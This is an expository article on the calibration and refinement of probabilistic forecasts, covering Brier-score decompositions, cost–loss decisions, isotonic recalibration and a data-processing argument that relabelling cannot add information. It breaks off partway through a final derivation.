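# Calibration and refinement of probabilistic forecasts: can recalibration make a forecast more useful for decisions?

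## What do calibration and refinement mean, and what makes a forecast useful?

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. A single forecast is hard to fault, since a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. A long record is easier to judge, and it can be judged separately on calibration and refinement. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains 70% of the time when the forecaster says 70%. Refinement is how well the forecaster distinguishes likely cases from unlikely ones, whatever probabilities are attached to them. Poor calibration looks easy to fix, because anyone with the past record can recalibrate the forecasts by relabelling the probabilities. For example, if it rained only 40% of the time when the forecaster said 70%, they can read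 each 70% as 40%. How much recalibration helps people who act on forecasts depends on what counts as a useful forecast.

Both ideas grew out of weather forecasting. Meteorologists give probabilities for the same sort of event day after day and soon learn the outcome, so their records are unusually easy to check. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, credits Glenn Brier, Ed Epstein and Allan Murphy with developing the basis of the checking methods in the decades after 1950. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, applied the meteorologists' idea of calibration to the theory of rational belief and proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect to be well calibrated. That left open how to compare two well-calibrated forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, compared them by refinement, a concept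 they had introduced in a paper the year before. Meteorologists usually call calibration "reliability", and they measure something close to refinement, which they call "resolution".

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Take an event that either happens or does not, such as rain on a given day. Write $Y=1$ for a rainy day, $Y=0$ for a dry one, and $X$ for the probability that the forecaster states beforehand. For each number $x$ that the forecaster uses, the conditional frequency is the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast:

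$$p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x).$$

The forecaster is calibrated if $p(x)=x$ for every prediction $x$ they make. A listener can then take the predictions "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg put it.

Now suppose two forecasters cover the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Forecaster A gives a 90% chance of rain on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of those. A gives a 60% chance on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 of those. Forecaster B gives a 30% chance every day.

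| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Conditional frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| A | 60% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

(The example treats these counts as the true frequencies. In a real record of this length, luck alone could shift them by several points.)

B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone who already knows that it rains on 30 days in 100, because B gives the same forecast every day. This is the base-rate forecast, the event's overall frequency, and DeGroot and Fienberg describe the forecaster who gives it as "clearly useless" to a listener who knows the rate. A's numbers are off by 30 points on one group of days and 50 on the other, but they pick out 40 days on which rain is six times as likely as on the rest.

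The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots the conditional frequency (vertical axis) against the stated probability (horizontal axis), with one dot for each probability the forecaster uses. A calibrated forecaster's dots lie on the diagonal. B has a single dot, at 30% across and 30% up, which is on the diagonal. A has two dots, one at 90% across and 60% up and the other at 60% across and 10% up. Both are well below the diagonal, where dots lie when a forecaster overstates the chance of rain.

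The diagram does not show how many days each dot represents, so it hides much of the refinement. Imagine two more forecasters for the same 100 days. The first says 0% on 63 days, all dry; 100% on 27 days, all wet; and 30% on the remaining 10, of which 3 are wet. The second says 0% on 7 days, all dry; 100% on 3 days, all wet; and 30% on the remaining 90, of which 27 are wet. Both reliability diagrams show the same three dots on the diagonal, at 0%, 30% and 100%, but the first forecaster leaves the listener in doubt on 10 days and the second on 90. Brown therefore advises reading the diagram together with other plots, including a histogram of how often the forecaster used each number.

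A contrast similar to the one between A and B appears in Brown's own data. Two experienced forecasters gave probabilities of in-flight icing near several large US cities, some as outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead and some as short-term forecasts 1 to 8 hours ahead. The outlooks were well calibrated, but the short-term forecasts were too high. When the forecasters said 50% in the short-term forecasts, icing occurred only about 25% of the time. The short-term forecasts were still better at separating cases with icing from cases without it. They averaged 66% when icing occurred and 37% when it did not, a gap of 29 points, while the outlooks averaged 59% and 45%, a gap of 14 points. Someone who looked only at the reliability diagrams would miss this difference and prefer the outlooks.

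### Refinement

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split forecasting into sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one sorts perfectly and labels correctly. Another who says 50% every day also labels correctly, but puts every day in one bin. A third who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones sorts as well as the first but gets both labels wrong. Calibration is how closely each label matches the frequency of rain in its bin. Refinement is how well the bins separate wet days from dry ones, so replacing the labels with colours would not change it.

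A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run no matter what the weather does. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise, which has to show in the refinement of the forecasts.

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with another number that depends only on the stated one. Perfect recalibration uses the true conditional frequency, so A's 90% becomes 60% and A's 60% becomes 10%. In practice, someone has to estimate those frequencies from earlier forecasts because, as Foster and Hart note, nobody knows a bin's average until the period is over. A forecaster who lowers the 90% after looking at a new satellite image is not recalibrating, because the new number depends on more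 than the old one.

Refinement differs from sharpness, the tendency to state probabilities near 0% and 100%, although Brown lists the two words as synonyms. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so one can measure it without observing the weather. Refinement also depends on how often it rains after each forecast. A person who tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasting 0% and 100% is as sharp as possible but has no refinement, because rain is equally common after either forecast. A's two labels are 30 points apart, but the frequencies behind them are 50 points apart, so A sorts days better than the labels suggest. For a calibrated forecaster, the labels match the frequencies, so both have the same spread.

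The formal definition compares two calibrated forecasters. Roughly, the first is at least as refined as the second if somebody who hears only the first could imitate the second by adding chance. Let $\nu_1(x)$ be the share of days on which the first forecaster says $x$, and $\nu_2(y)$ the share on which the second says $y$. DeGroot and Fienberg require a set of probabilities $h(y\mid x)$, summing to 1 over $y$ for each $x$, such that

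$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,\nu_1(x)=\nu_2(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_x h(y\mid x)\,x\,\nu_1(x)=y\,\nu_2(y).$$

Here $h(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the imitator announces $y$ after hearing $x$. The first equation makes the imitator use each number as often as the second forecaster does, and the second equation keeps the imitation calibrated. An imitator can match B by ignoring what it hears and always saying 30%, so B is the least refined calibrated forecaster for these 100 days. A with corrected labels ranks above B. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Many pairs in between have no ranking, because neither forecaster's numbers are enough to imitate the other's.

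### Users, costs and scores

A forecast can only be useful to a user with something at stake. The simplest model of such a user is the cost–loss problem, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Each day the user can pay a fixed cost $C$ for protection. Without protection, the user suffers a larger loss $L$ if the event happens and loses nothing if it doesn't.

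Suppose protection costs $C=4$ and unprotected rain costs $L=10$. If the chance of rain is $q$, protecting always costs 4, and not protecting costs $10q$ on average. Protecting is cheaper on average when $10q>4$, or when the chance of rain exceeds 40%. In general, the user should protect when $q>C/L$.

The right threshold varies widely between users. Among the studies that Richardson cites, the ratio $C/L$ is 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, so 40% is high by comparison. This is a good reason for forecasters to give probabilities and let users decide whether to act. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a person for whom an umbrella is worth carrying once the chance of rain passes 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold would give this person better actual results over the whole period.

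The cost–loss problem is a crude model. It assumes that protection always works. Richardson notes that it also assumes the user can express every consequence as a number and cares only about the average expense.

A forecaster with thousands of users cannot look up everybody's costs, which is one reason to have general-purpose scores as well. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The standard one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over $n$ days:

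$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-y_t)^2.$$

To see that it is proper, let the true chance be $p$ and let the forecaster say $x$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $x=p$. The plain distance between forecast and outcome may look just as reasonable, but it is not proper. With a true chance of 30% the expected distance is $0.3+0.4x$, so a forecaster who wants a good score should say 0%.

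Over the 100 days, B's Brier score is 0.21 and A's is 0.336. Lower scores are better, so B does better even though A sorts the days well, because the Brier score also penalizes A's miscalibrated probabilities.

Any decision problem can be turned into a scoring rule by having the user act as if the forecast were true and making the user's loss the forecaster's penalty. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, set out the well-known result that such a rule is always proper, because no false probability can lead the user to a better action, on average, than the true one. Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. For the cost–loss problem, the score depends only on the outcome and on whether the forecast is above or below 40%.

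### Decision value and face-value result

Two users can get different results from the same forecasts. The first believes the stated probabilities. If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, this user protects whenever the forecaster says more than 40%. The second treats the forecast as a signal and wants to know how often it rains when this forecaster says 90%. The face-value result is the first user's average result. The decision value is the best average result that any rule for choosing actions from forecasts could achieve.

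In symbols, let $u(a,y)$ be the user's result from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, with expenses counted as negative, and let $a^*(x)$ be the best action if the chance really were $x$. Over $n$ days the face-value result $U$ and the decision value $V$ are

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}u\big(a^*(x_t),y_t\big), \qquad V=\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}u\big(r(x_t),y_t\big),$$

where $r$ runs over all rules that assign an action to each stated probability. Foster and Hart work with the same two quantities. Their difference, $V-U$, is the calibration regret. It is never negative, because believing the forecast is itself one of the rules. For a calibrated forecaster it is zero, since the number this forecaster states is the very frequency on which a well-informed user would act.

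Wrong labels don't always cause regret, though. In the earlier example, it rains every other day, and the forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, a user who believes the forecasts protects on exactly the wet days, which is the best anyone could do. If protection costs 8 instead, the threshold for protecting rises to 80%, so the believing user never protects and pays 10 every second day, or 5 a day on average. A user who has noticed that 75% always means rain protects on those days and pays 4 a day on average, so the believing user's regret is 1 a day. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) belongs to a line of research that measures miscalibration by its effect on the people who use the probabilities rather than by the numerical size of the error.

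Which of two calibrated forecasters is more useful can also depend on the decision. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. One forecaster identifies 10 days that are certain to be wet and gives a 22% chance of rain on the rest (20 wet days in 90). Another identifies 30 days that are certain to be dry and gives a 43% chance on the rest (30 in 70). Neither is more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense. If protection costs 4 and rain without protection costs 10, users pay a total of 240 with the first forecaster and 280 with the second. If protection costs only 1, they pay 100 with the first and 70 with the second, so the second is more useful.

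Meteorologists had measures of both kinds by about 2000. Daniel Wilks and David Richardson each worked out how much a forecast saves a user in the cost–loss problem, compared with knowing only the base rate. Brown explains that the two measures differ mainly in how they treat poor calibration. Wilks's measure penalises it, but Richardson's does not, because it lets each user choose whichever threshold on the forecaster's scale works best, even if it is far from the user's own $C/L$.

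The question "can recalibration make a forecast more useful for decisions?" has two meanings. One is whether relabelling raises $V$, the best result available to a user who has learned how to read the forecaster. The other is whether it raises $U$, the result for a user who believes the numbers. $U$ and $V$ are equal for B but differ for A, because both of A's numbers are above the 40% threshold, yet the event happens only 10% of the time when A gives one of them.

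## How does a forecast's score split into calibration and refinement?

Part of A's Brier score of 0.336 arises because A's stated probabilities don't match how often it rains. The rest comes from the uncertainty about rain that remains even for a listener who knows how often it rains after each of A's forecasts. A few lines of algebra separate the two parts.

Group the days by the stated probability. Let $\nu(x)$ be the share of days on which the forecaster says $x$, and $p(x)$ the conditional frequency of rain on those days. Their average penalty is

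$$p(x)(1-x)^2+(1-p(x))\,x^2=x^2-2x\,p(x)+p(x).$$

Adding and subtracting $p(x)^2$ turns the right-hand side into $(x-p(x))^2+p(x)(1-p(x))$. Averaging over all the days gives

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_x\nu(x)\,(x-p(x))^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\nu(x)\,p(x)(1-p(x))}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

In the reliability diagram, miscalibration is the average squared vertical distance between the dots and the diagonal, weighting each dot by its number of days. Refinement loss depends only on how often it rains in each group. A group adds nothing to this loss if rain always or never follows the forecast, and adds the most if rain follows half the time.

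A forecasts 90% on 40 of the 100 days, and the event occurs on 60% of them. On the other 60 days, A forecasts 60%, and the event occurs on 10% of them. A's miscalibration is therefore $0.4(0.3)^2+0.6(0.5)^2=0.186$, and its refinement loss is $0.4(0.6)(0.4)+0.6(0.1)(0.9)=0.150$.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.336 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
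| A, perfectly recalibrated | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

More than half of A's penalty comes from the labels. With correct labels, A would beat B comfortably.

### Murphy's three terms

Meteorologists usually split the score into three terms. The average of $p(x)$ over all the days is the base rate $\bar p$, so the refinement loss can also be written as

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_x\nu(x)\,(p(x)-\bar p)^2.$$

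Substituting this into the first split gives the form that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is another name for the miscalibration term, and a confusing one, because a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero. Uncertainty is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the Brier score of the base-rate forecast. It is 0.210 here and is the same for every forecaster forecasting the same days. Resolution measures how far each group's observed frequency is from the base rate. A's resolution is $0.4(0.3)^2+0.6(0.2)^2=0.060$, and B's is zero.

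Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same terms as Murphy's long derivation by scoring three sets of forecasts for the same days: the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. For A, these scores are 0.336, 0.150 and 0.210. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.336 − 0.150 = 0.186), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate (0.210 − 0.150 = 0.060).

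*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means that it scores better than always forecasting the base rate. A fails this test because its resolution is 0.060 and its reliability term is 0.186. The test suits someone who has to use A's forecasts unchanged, but someone with A's past record can recalibrate them first, and then only the resolution matters.

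The names vary between fields. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, lists "sharpness", "resolution" and "sufficiency" as other names for refinement, but sharpness and resolution measure different things. Resolution is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts (*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 2026), while one measure of sharpness is the variance of the stated probabilities. A has a resolution of 0.060 and a sharpness of 0.022 by this measure. The forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0% and 100% has a resolution of zero and a sharpness of 0.25. That forecaster's Brier score on these days would be 0.50, the sum of 0.29 miscalibration and 0.21 refinement loss.

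Refinement loss and resolution always rank forecasters for the same days in the same order, because the two add up to the uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. The rankings can differ when the forecasts are for different places. Where it rains on 5% of days, the base-rate forecast has zero resolution, yet its refinement loss is about 0.048, far lower than A's, only because the weather there is easier to predict.

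### Other scoring rules

The same split works for every proper scoring rule. Let $s(x,p)$ be the expected penalty for saying $x$ when the true chance is $p$. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, defines two quantities from it:

$$e(p)=s(p,p),\qquad d(x,p)=s(x,p)-s(p,p).$$

The entropy $e(p)$ is the expected penalty for stating the true chance. The divergence $d(x,p)$ is the extra penalty for saying $x$ instead, and it is never negative if the rule is proper. On days when the forecaster says $x$, the average penalty is $s(x,p(x))$, which equals $d(x,p(x))+e(p(x))$. Averaging over all the days gives

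$$\text{expected score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d(X,p(X))}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,e(p(X))}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

This is the partition theorem that DeGroot and Fienberg proved for events that either happen or don't. Each rule has its own entropy and divergence:

| Scoring rule | Penalty | Divergence $d(x,p)$ | Entropy $e(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(x-y)^2$ | $(x-p)^2$ | $p(1-p)$ |
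| Logarithmic | minus the log of the probability given to the actual outcome | $p\log\frac{p}{x}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-x}$ | $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ |
| Cost–loss | the expense of a user who believes $x$ | zero if $x$ and $p$ call for the same action, otherwise the difference between $C$ and $pL$ | the smaller of $C$ and $pL$ |

With natural logarithms, A's logarithmic score is 0.919, of which 0.455 is miscalibration and 0.464 is refinement loss. B scores 0.611, so B is also better than A under this rule, but worse than a recalibrated A.

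In the cost–loss row, the miscalibration term is the calibration regret, and the refinement loss is the lowest average expense that any user of the forecast could achieve, which is the decision value with its sign reversed. The cost–loss rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a false probability that leads to the right action scores as well as the true one. A miscalibrated forecaster can therefore have a miscalibration term of zero. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, only a calibrated forecaster has a miscalibration term of zero.

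Their theorem also implies that if one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, in the formal sense, no proper scoring rule gives the first a worse score. For each $x$, the expected penalty $s(x,p)$ is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The entropy $e(p)$ is the lowest of these lines at each $p$, so its curve bends downwards, and merging groups with different frequencies can't lower the average entropy. Merging A's two groups, for example, raises the Brier refinement loss from 0.150 to 0.210.

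When neither forecaster is more refined than the other, their ranking depends on the scoring rule. Of the two calibrated forecasters described earlier, one identifies 10 days that are certain to be wet, and the other identifies 30 that are certain to be dry. The first has the better Brier score, 0.156 against 0.171, but the second is more useful to someone for whom protection costs 1 and unprotected rain costs 10. A better Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast for a particular user.

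Bröcker derived the full split for events with several outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine. Each forecast is then a list of probabilities, and $p(x)$ becomes a list of frequencies. Bröcker also separated uncertainty from resolution, which generalises Murphy's three terms to all strictly proper scores. Calibration is harder with more outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg note that a forecaster calibrated for "rain" against "no rain" may not be calibrated once "rain" is divided into several kinds.

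### What recalibration can change

Write $g(x)$ for the number that replaces $x$ in a recalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, show that the new expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,e(p(X))+\mathbb{E}\,d(g(X),p(X)).$$

The first term is the original refinement loss, which does not depend on $g$. The second is zero under perfect recalibration, when $g(x)=p(x)$. So no relabelling of A can bring its Brier score below 0.150. Zhu and Ebert make the same point to forecasters in Murphy's terms, saying that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

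Imperfect recalibration misses some of the possible gain. DeGroot and Fienberg consider a forecaster who may state only certain probabilities. Such a forecaster should choose the permitted probability with the lowest expected penalty. If A could state only multiples of 25%, the best choices would be 50% and 0%, giving a Brier score of 0.160.

Recalibration can also do damage by merging groups. Relabelling both of A's forecasts as 30% would make them perfectly calibrated but discard all of A's information about the weather. The result would be the same as B's forecast, with a score of 0.210.

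### Grouping loss

Refinement loss can occur because the forecaster lacks evidence or because the forecaster has the evidence but fails to use it. Masnadi-Shirazi argues that only the first is possible, so refinement depends on the data, not the forecaster's skill. The argument depends on the assumption that different evidence always leads to different forecasts. In that case, the forecast identifies the evidence exactly, and recalibration recovers the true chance given that evidence.

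Real forecasters often give the same number in different situations. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore compare the forecast with $q$, the chance of the event given all the evidence available to the forecaster. For the Brier score they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(X-p(X))^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(p(X)-q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

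In their example, cases fall into two equally large groups, and the event has a 90% chance in the first and a 10% chance in the second. The forecaster can see which group each case belongs to but says 50% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases. The grouping loss is $(0.5-0.9)^2=0.16$ for the first group and the same for the second. Irreducible uncertainty adds 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.25. Recalibration would not change the forecasts, but a forecaster who said 90% for the first group and 10% for the second would score 0.09.

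"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the available evidence. A new instrument could split the 90% group into cases with higher and lower chances. The paper adds a fourth term for such differences.

They also ran a simulation with known true chances, comparing a model that used one of two relevant variables, a model that used both, and a model with coarsely rounded forecasts. Recalibration removed nearly all of each model's miscalibration but barely changed its grouping loss. Using both variables reduced the grouping loss, and rounding increased it. Outside simulations, nobody knows $q$, so an analyst has to estimate it with another model. For example, an analyst cannot tell from A's refinement loss of 0.150 how much a better forecaster could have achieved with the same satellite images.

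### Estimating the terms

So far we have treated the conditional frequencies as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from a limited record, and chance variation then looks like miscalibration. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days. By chance, the observed frequency of wet days will typically miss 30% by about 14 points, and the analyst counts the square of that gap as miscalibration. The estimated refinement loss is too low by the same amount on average, because the analyst has fitted the frequencies to the same days used for scoring. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual estimate therefore overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

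The problem is worst when nearly all the forecasts are distinct, as they are for most statistical models. If A added a different meaningless decimal to every forecast, saying 90.01% one day and 90.02% the next, each number would occur only once, and its observed frequency would be either 0% or 100%. The estimated refinement loss would fall to zero, as if A's forecasts separated the outcomes perfectly, and the whole score of about 0.336 would count as miscalibration.

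The traditional remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, but the results depend on how the bins are chosen. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, regroup 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. With ten bins, most of the forecasts look slightly too low. With five, the higher forecasts look about 10 points too low, and with two, most of the detail disappears. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, found that even switching between 9, 10 and 11 bins drastically changed the reliability diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger.

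Siegert explains that Murphy's formulas, applied to bins, split the score that the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its bin's average. The terms therefore need not add up to the score of the original forecasts. Calculating the terms as differences between scores avoids this mismatch, because the reliability term then includes any gain or loss from averaging within bins.

### Isotonic regression

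Dimitriadis and colleagues instead determine the bins from the data. Their method, isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher forecast never goes with a lower frequency of the event. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and averages their outcomes, repeating this until no such pair remains.

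For example, suppose forecasts of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90% are followed by dry, wet, dry, dry, wet and wet days. The day with the 20% forecast was wet and the day with the higher 35% forecast was dry, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a rain frequency of one half. That is higher than the frequency of zero for the 50% forecast, so the algorithm adds that day to the group, which lowers the group's frequency to one third. The recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%.

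Forecasts with the same recalibrated probability act as a bin, but nobody has to choose the number or width of the bins. For a leading European weather model's forecasts in Niamey, the method changed every chance of rain between 9/52 and 20/52 to 12.5%, and every chance between 21/52 and 42/52 to 48.1%. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) state Murphy's identity for frequencies estimated in this way.

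The six-day example also shows the method's weakness, since a few lucky days can produce forecasts of 0% and 100%. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the calibration error after isotonic recalibration shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But the bound on that error shrinks slowly, roughly with the sixth root of the sample size, so making it ten times tighter takes about a million times as much data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado saw the effect of limited data when they recalibrated credit risk models with a related method that also preserves the order of the forecasts. The logarithmic score of a logistic regression improved from 0.73 to 0.55, but that of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, worsened from 0.52 to 0.63.

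Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, prefer to recalibrate with a straight line, because isotonic regression can overfit and its errors are hard to quantify for data collected over time. A line misses curved patterns of miscalibration, but it lets them test whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or resolution. They apply it to forecasts of how much a stock-index future will fluctuate. A model that uses prices from within each day scores 1.775, and a standard model without them scores 2.522 (lower is better). The first model has higher miscalibration (0.034 against 0.000) but much higher resolution (6.732 against 5.951). A regulator who relied only on a common calibration test would discard the better forecasts, because the test rejects the first model and accepts the second.

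A low miscalibration term can similarly mislead someone choosing a recalibration method. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, compared methods on seven models that sort small photographs into ten classes. Histogram binning, which gives every forecast in a bin the same new probability, cut the average miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 when applied to each class separately (all scores here are in hundredths of a Brier point). But it cut the resolution from 8.282 to 7.177, and the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.781 to 1.832. The models misclassified 11% of the photographs instead of 5%. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which avoids giving many forecasts the same value, lowered the Brier score to 0.764 without reducing the resolution.

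### Forecasts of whole distributions

Some forecasts give a probability distribution over a range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's possible temperatures. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) ranks the definitions of calibration for such forecasts by strength. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is very hard to check because a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution twice.

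Analysts therefore use weaker definitions. Threshold calibration requires the forecast probability of a temperature at or below each threshold, such as 20 degrees, to be calibrated. Probabilistic calibration requires the temperature to fall below the forecast's 10% point on 10% of days, below its 50% point on half of them, and so on. Marginal calibration requires only that the forecast distributions, averaged over all days, match the overall distribution of temperatures. For a single yes-or-no event, auto-calibration, threshold calibration and probabilistic calibration are equivalent, while marginal calibration is weaker.

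With more than two outcomes, the size of the miscalibration term depends on how calibration is defined. When Resin checked each of the ten classes separately, histogram binning had very low miscalibration. But the new probabilities it gave a photograph did not have to add up to one, and the miscalibration was large when Resin checked all ten classes together.

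## Why can recalibration not add information?

Perfect recalibration cuts A's Brier score from 0.336 to 0.150 but leaves its refinement loss unchanged. Recalibration uses only the number A states, so anyone who hears that number could do the relabelling themselves. They therefore learn nothing about rain from the new number that they couldn't learn from the old one. This is the data processing argument, and it has little to do with the Brier score in particular. Information theorists usually prove it for information measured in bits, but people who act on forecasts care about the consequences of their decisions, so it also needs a proof for scores and decisions.

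### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the chance of rain is $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is the entropy of the logarithmic scoring rule, with logarithms to base 2. It is 1 bit at 50%, where rain is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, and zero at 0% and 100%. The information that a forecast $X$ carries about rain $Y$ is the average drop in entropy when a listener hears the forecast. Its technical name is mutual information:

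$$I(Y;X)=h(\bar p)-\sum_x \nu(x)\,h(p(x)).$$

Before hearing A's forecast, the listener knows only that it rains on 30% of days, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. When A says 90%, it rains on 60% of days, and the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. When A says 60%, it rains on 10% of days, and the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The average over all 100 days is 0.67 bits, so A's forecasts carry about 0.21 bits of information about rain. B's forecast never changes, so it carries no information. Forecasts that were always right would carry the full 0.88 bits.

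Hearing A say 90% leaves a listener less certain than before, because it moves the probability from 30% to 60%, which is closer to 50%. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, lecture notes from 2016, gives a similar example in which one observation raises the entropy. However, the average entropy after an observation, taken over all possible observations, is never higher than the entropy before it.

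The formula for $I(Y;X)$ uses A's stated probabilities only to sort the days into groups. Mutual information is defined for "apples and oranges", in the notes' phrase, as well as for numbers. If A said "apple" instead of 90% and "orange" instead of 60%, the mutual information would still be 0.21 bits. It is also still 0.21 bits after perfect recalibration, when A says 60% and 10%.

For the general proof, let $Z=g(X)$ be the relabelled forecast. Once the listener knows $X$, they know $Z$ too, whether or not it rains. In symbols,

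$$P(Z=z\mid X=x,\,Y=y)=P(Z=z\mid X=x),$$

which means that $Z$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the average entropy left after hearing $X$. Two facts then give the result:

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X,Z)\le H(Y\mid Z).$$

The equality holds because $Z$ adds nothing for someone who already has $X$. The inequality holds because hearing an extra forecast never raises the average entropy. Subtracting both ends from $h(\bar p)$ gives the data processing inequality,

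$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X).$$

In *Lecture 4* of a university course on information theory, Xie derives the same result and summarises it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof also shows that a relabelling loses $I(Y;X\mid Z)$, the information about rain that the old forecast would still give to someone who has heard the new one.

The relabelling may also involve chance. Suppose a listener hears A's number, rolls a die, and announces a number that depends on both. As long as the die has nothing to do with the weather, $Z$ and $Y$ are still independent given $X$, and the same proof applies.

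The same inequality applies one step earlier, when the forecaster turns evidence into a forecast. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use it to explain why a perfectly calibrated classifier, a program that assigns cases to classes, may still be far from the best possible one. The true probability given all the evidence keeps all the information in that evidence about the event, but the classifier's output generally keeps less. Recalibration uses only that output, so it can't recover the lost information.

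Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that under the logarithmic score, this earlier loss is exactly the grouping loss. In their example, a forecaster can tell cases with a 90% chance of the event from cases with a 10% chance, but says 50% every time. The forecast carries none of the 0.53 bits of information that the evidence carries about the event.

### Proof for every proper scoring rule

The proof relies on the fact that hearing more never raises average entropy. This is true because $h$ is concave, meaning its curve never bends upwards. The entropy $e$ of every proper scoring rule is also concave, so a similar proof works for every such rule.

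Let $r(z)$ be how often it rains when the new forecast is $z$. The days with new label $z$ are simply the days with the old labels that $g$ turns into $z$. So $r(z)$ is the average of the old conditional frequencies over those days:

$$r(z)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(X)\mid Z=z\,].$$

For a concave function, the value at an average is at least the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). Hence

$$e(r(z))\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,e(p(X))\mid Z=z\,],$$

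and averaging over all the days gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,e(r(Z))\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,e(p(X)).$$

The left-hand side is the new forecast's refinement loss, and the right-hand side is the old forecast's. Relabelling can therefore raise the refinement loss but can't lower it. For the logarithmic rule, this is the data processing inequality again, because information is the uncertainty minus the refinement loss.

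Bröcker calculates the size of the increase. It is the average divergence between the new group's frequency and the old one's:

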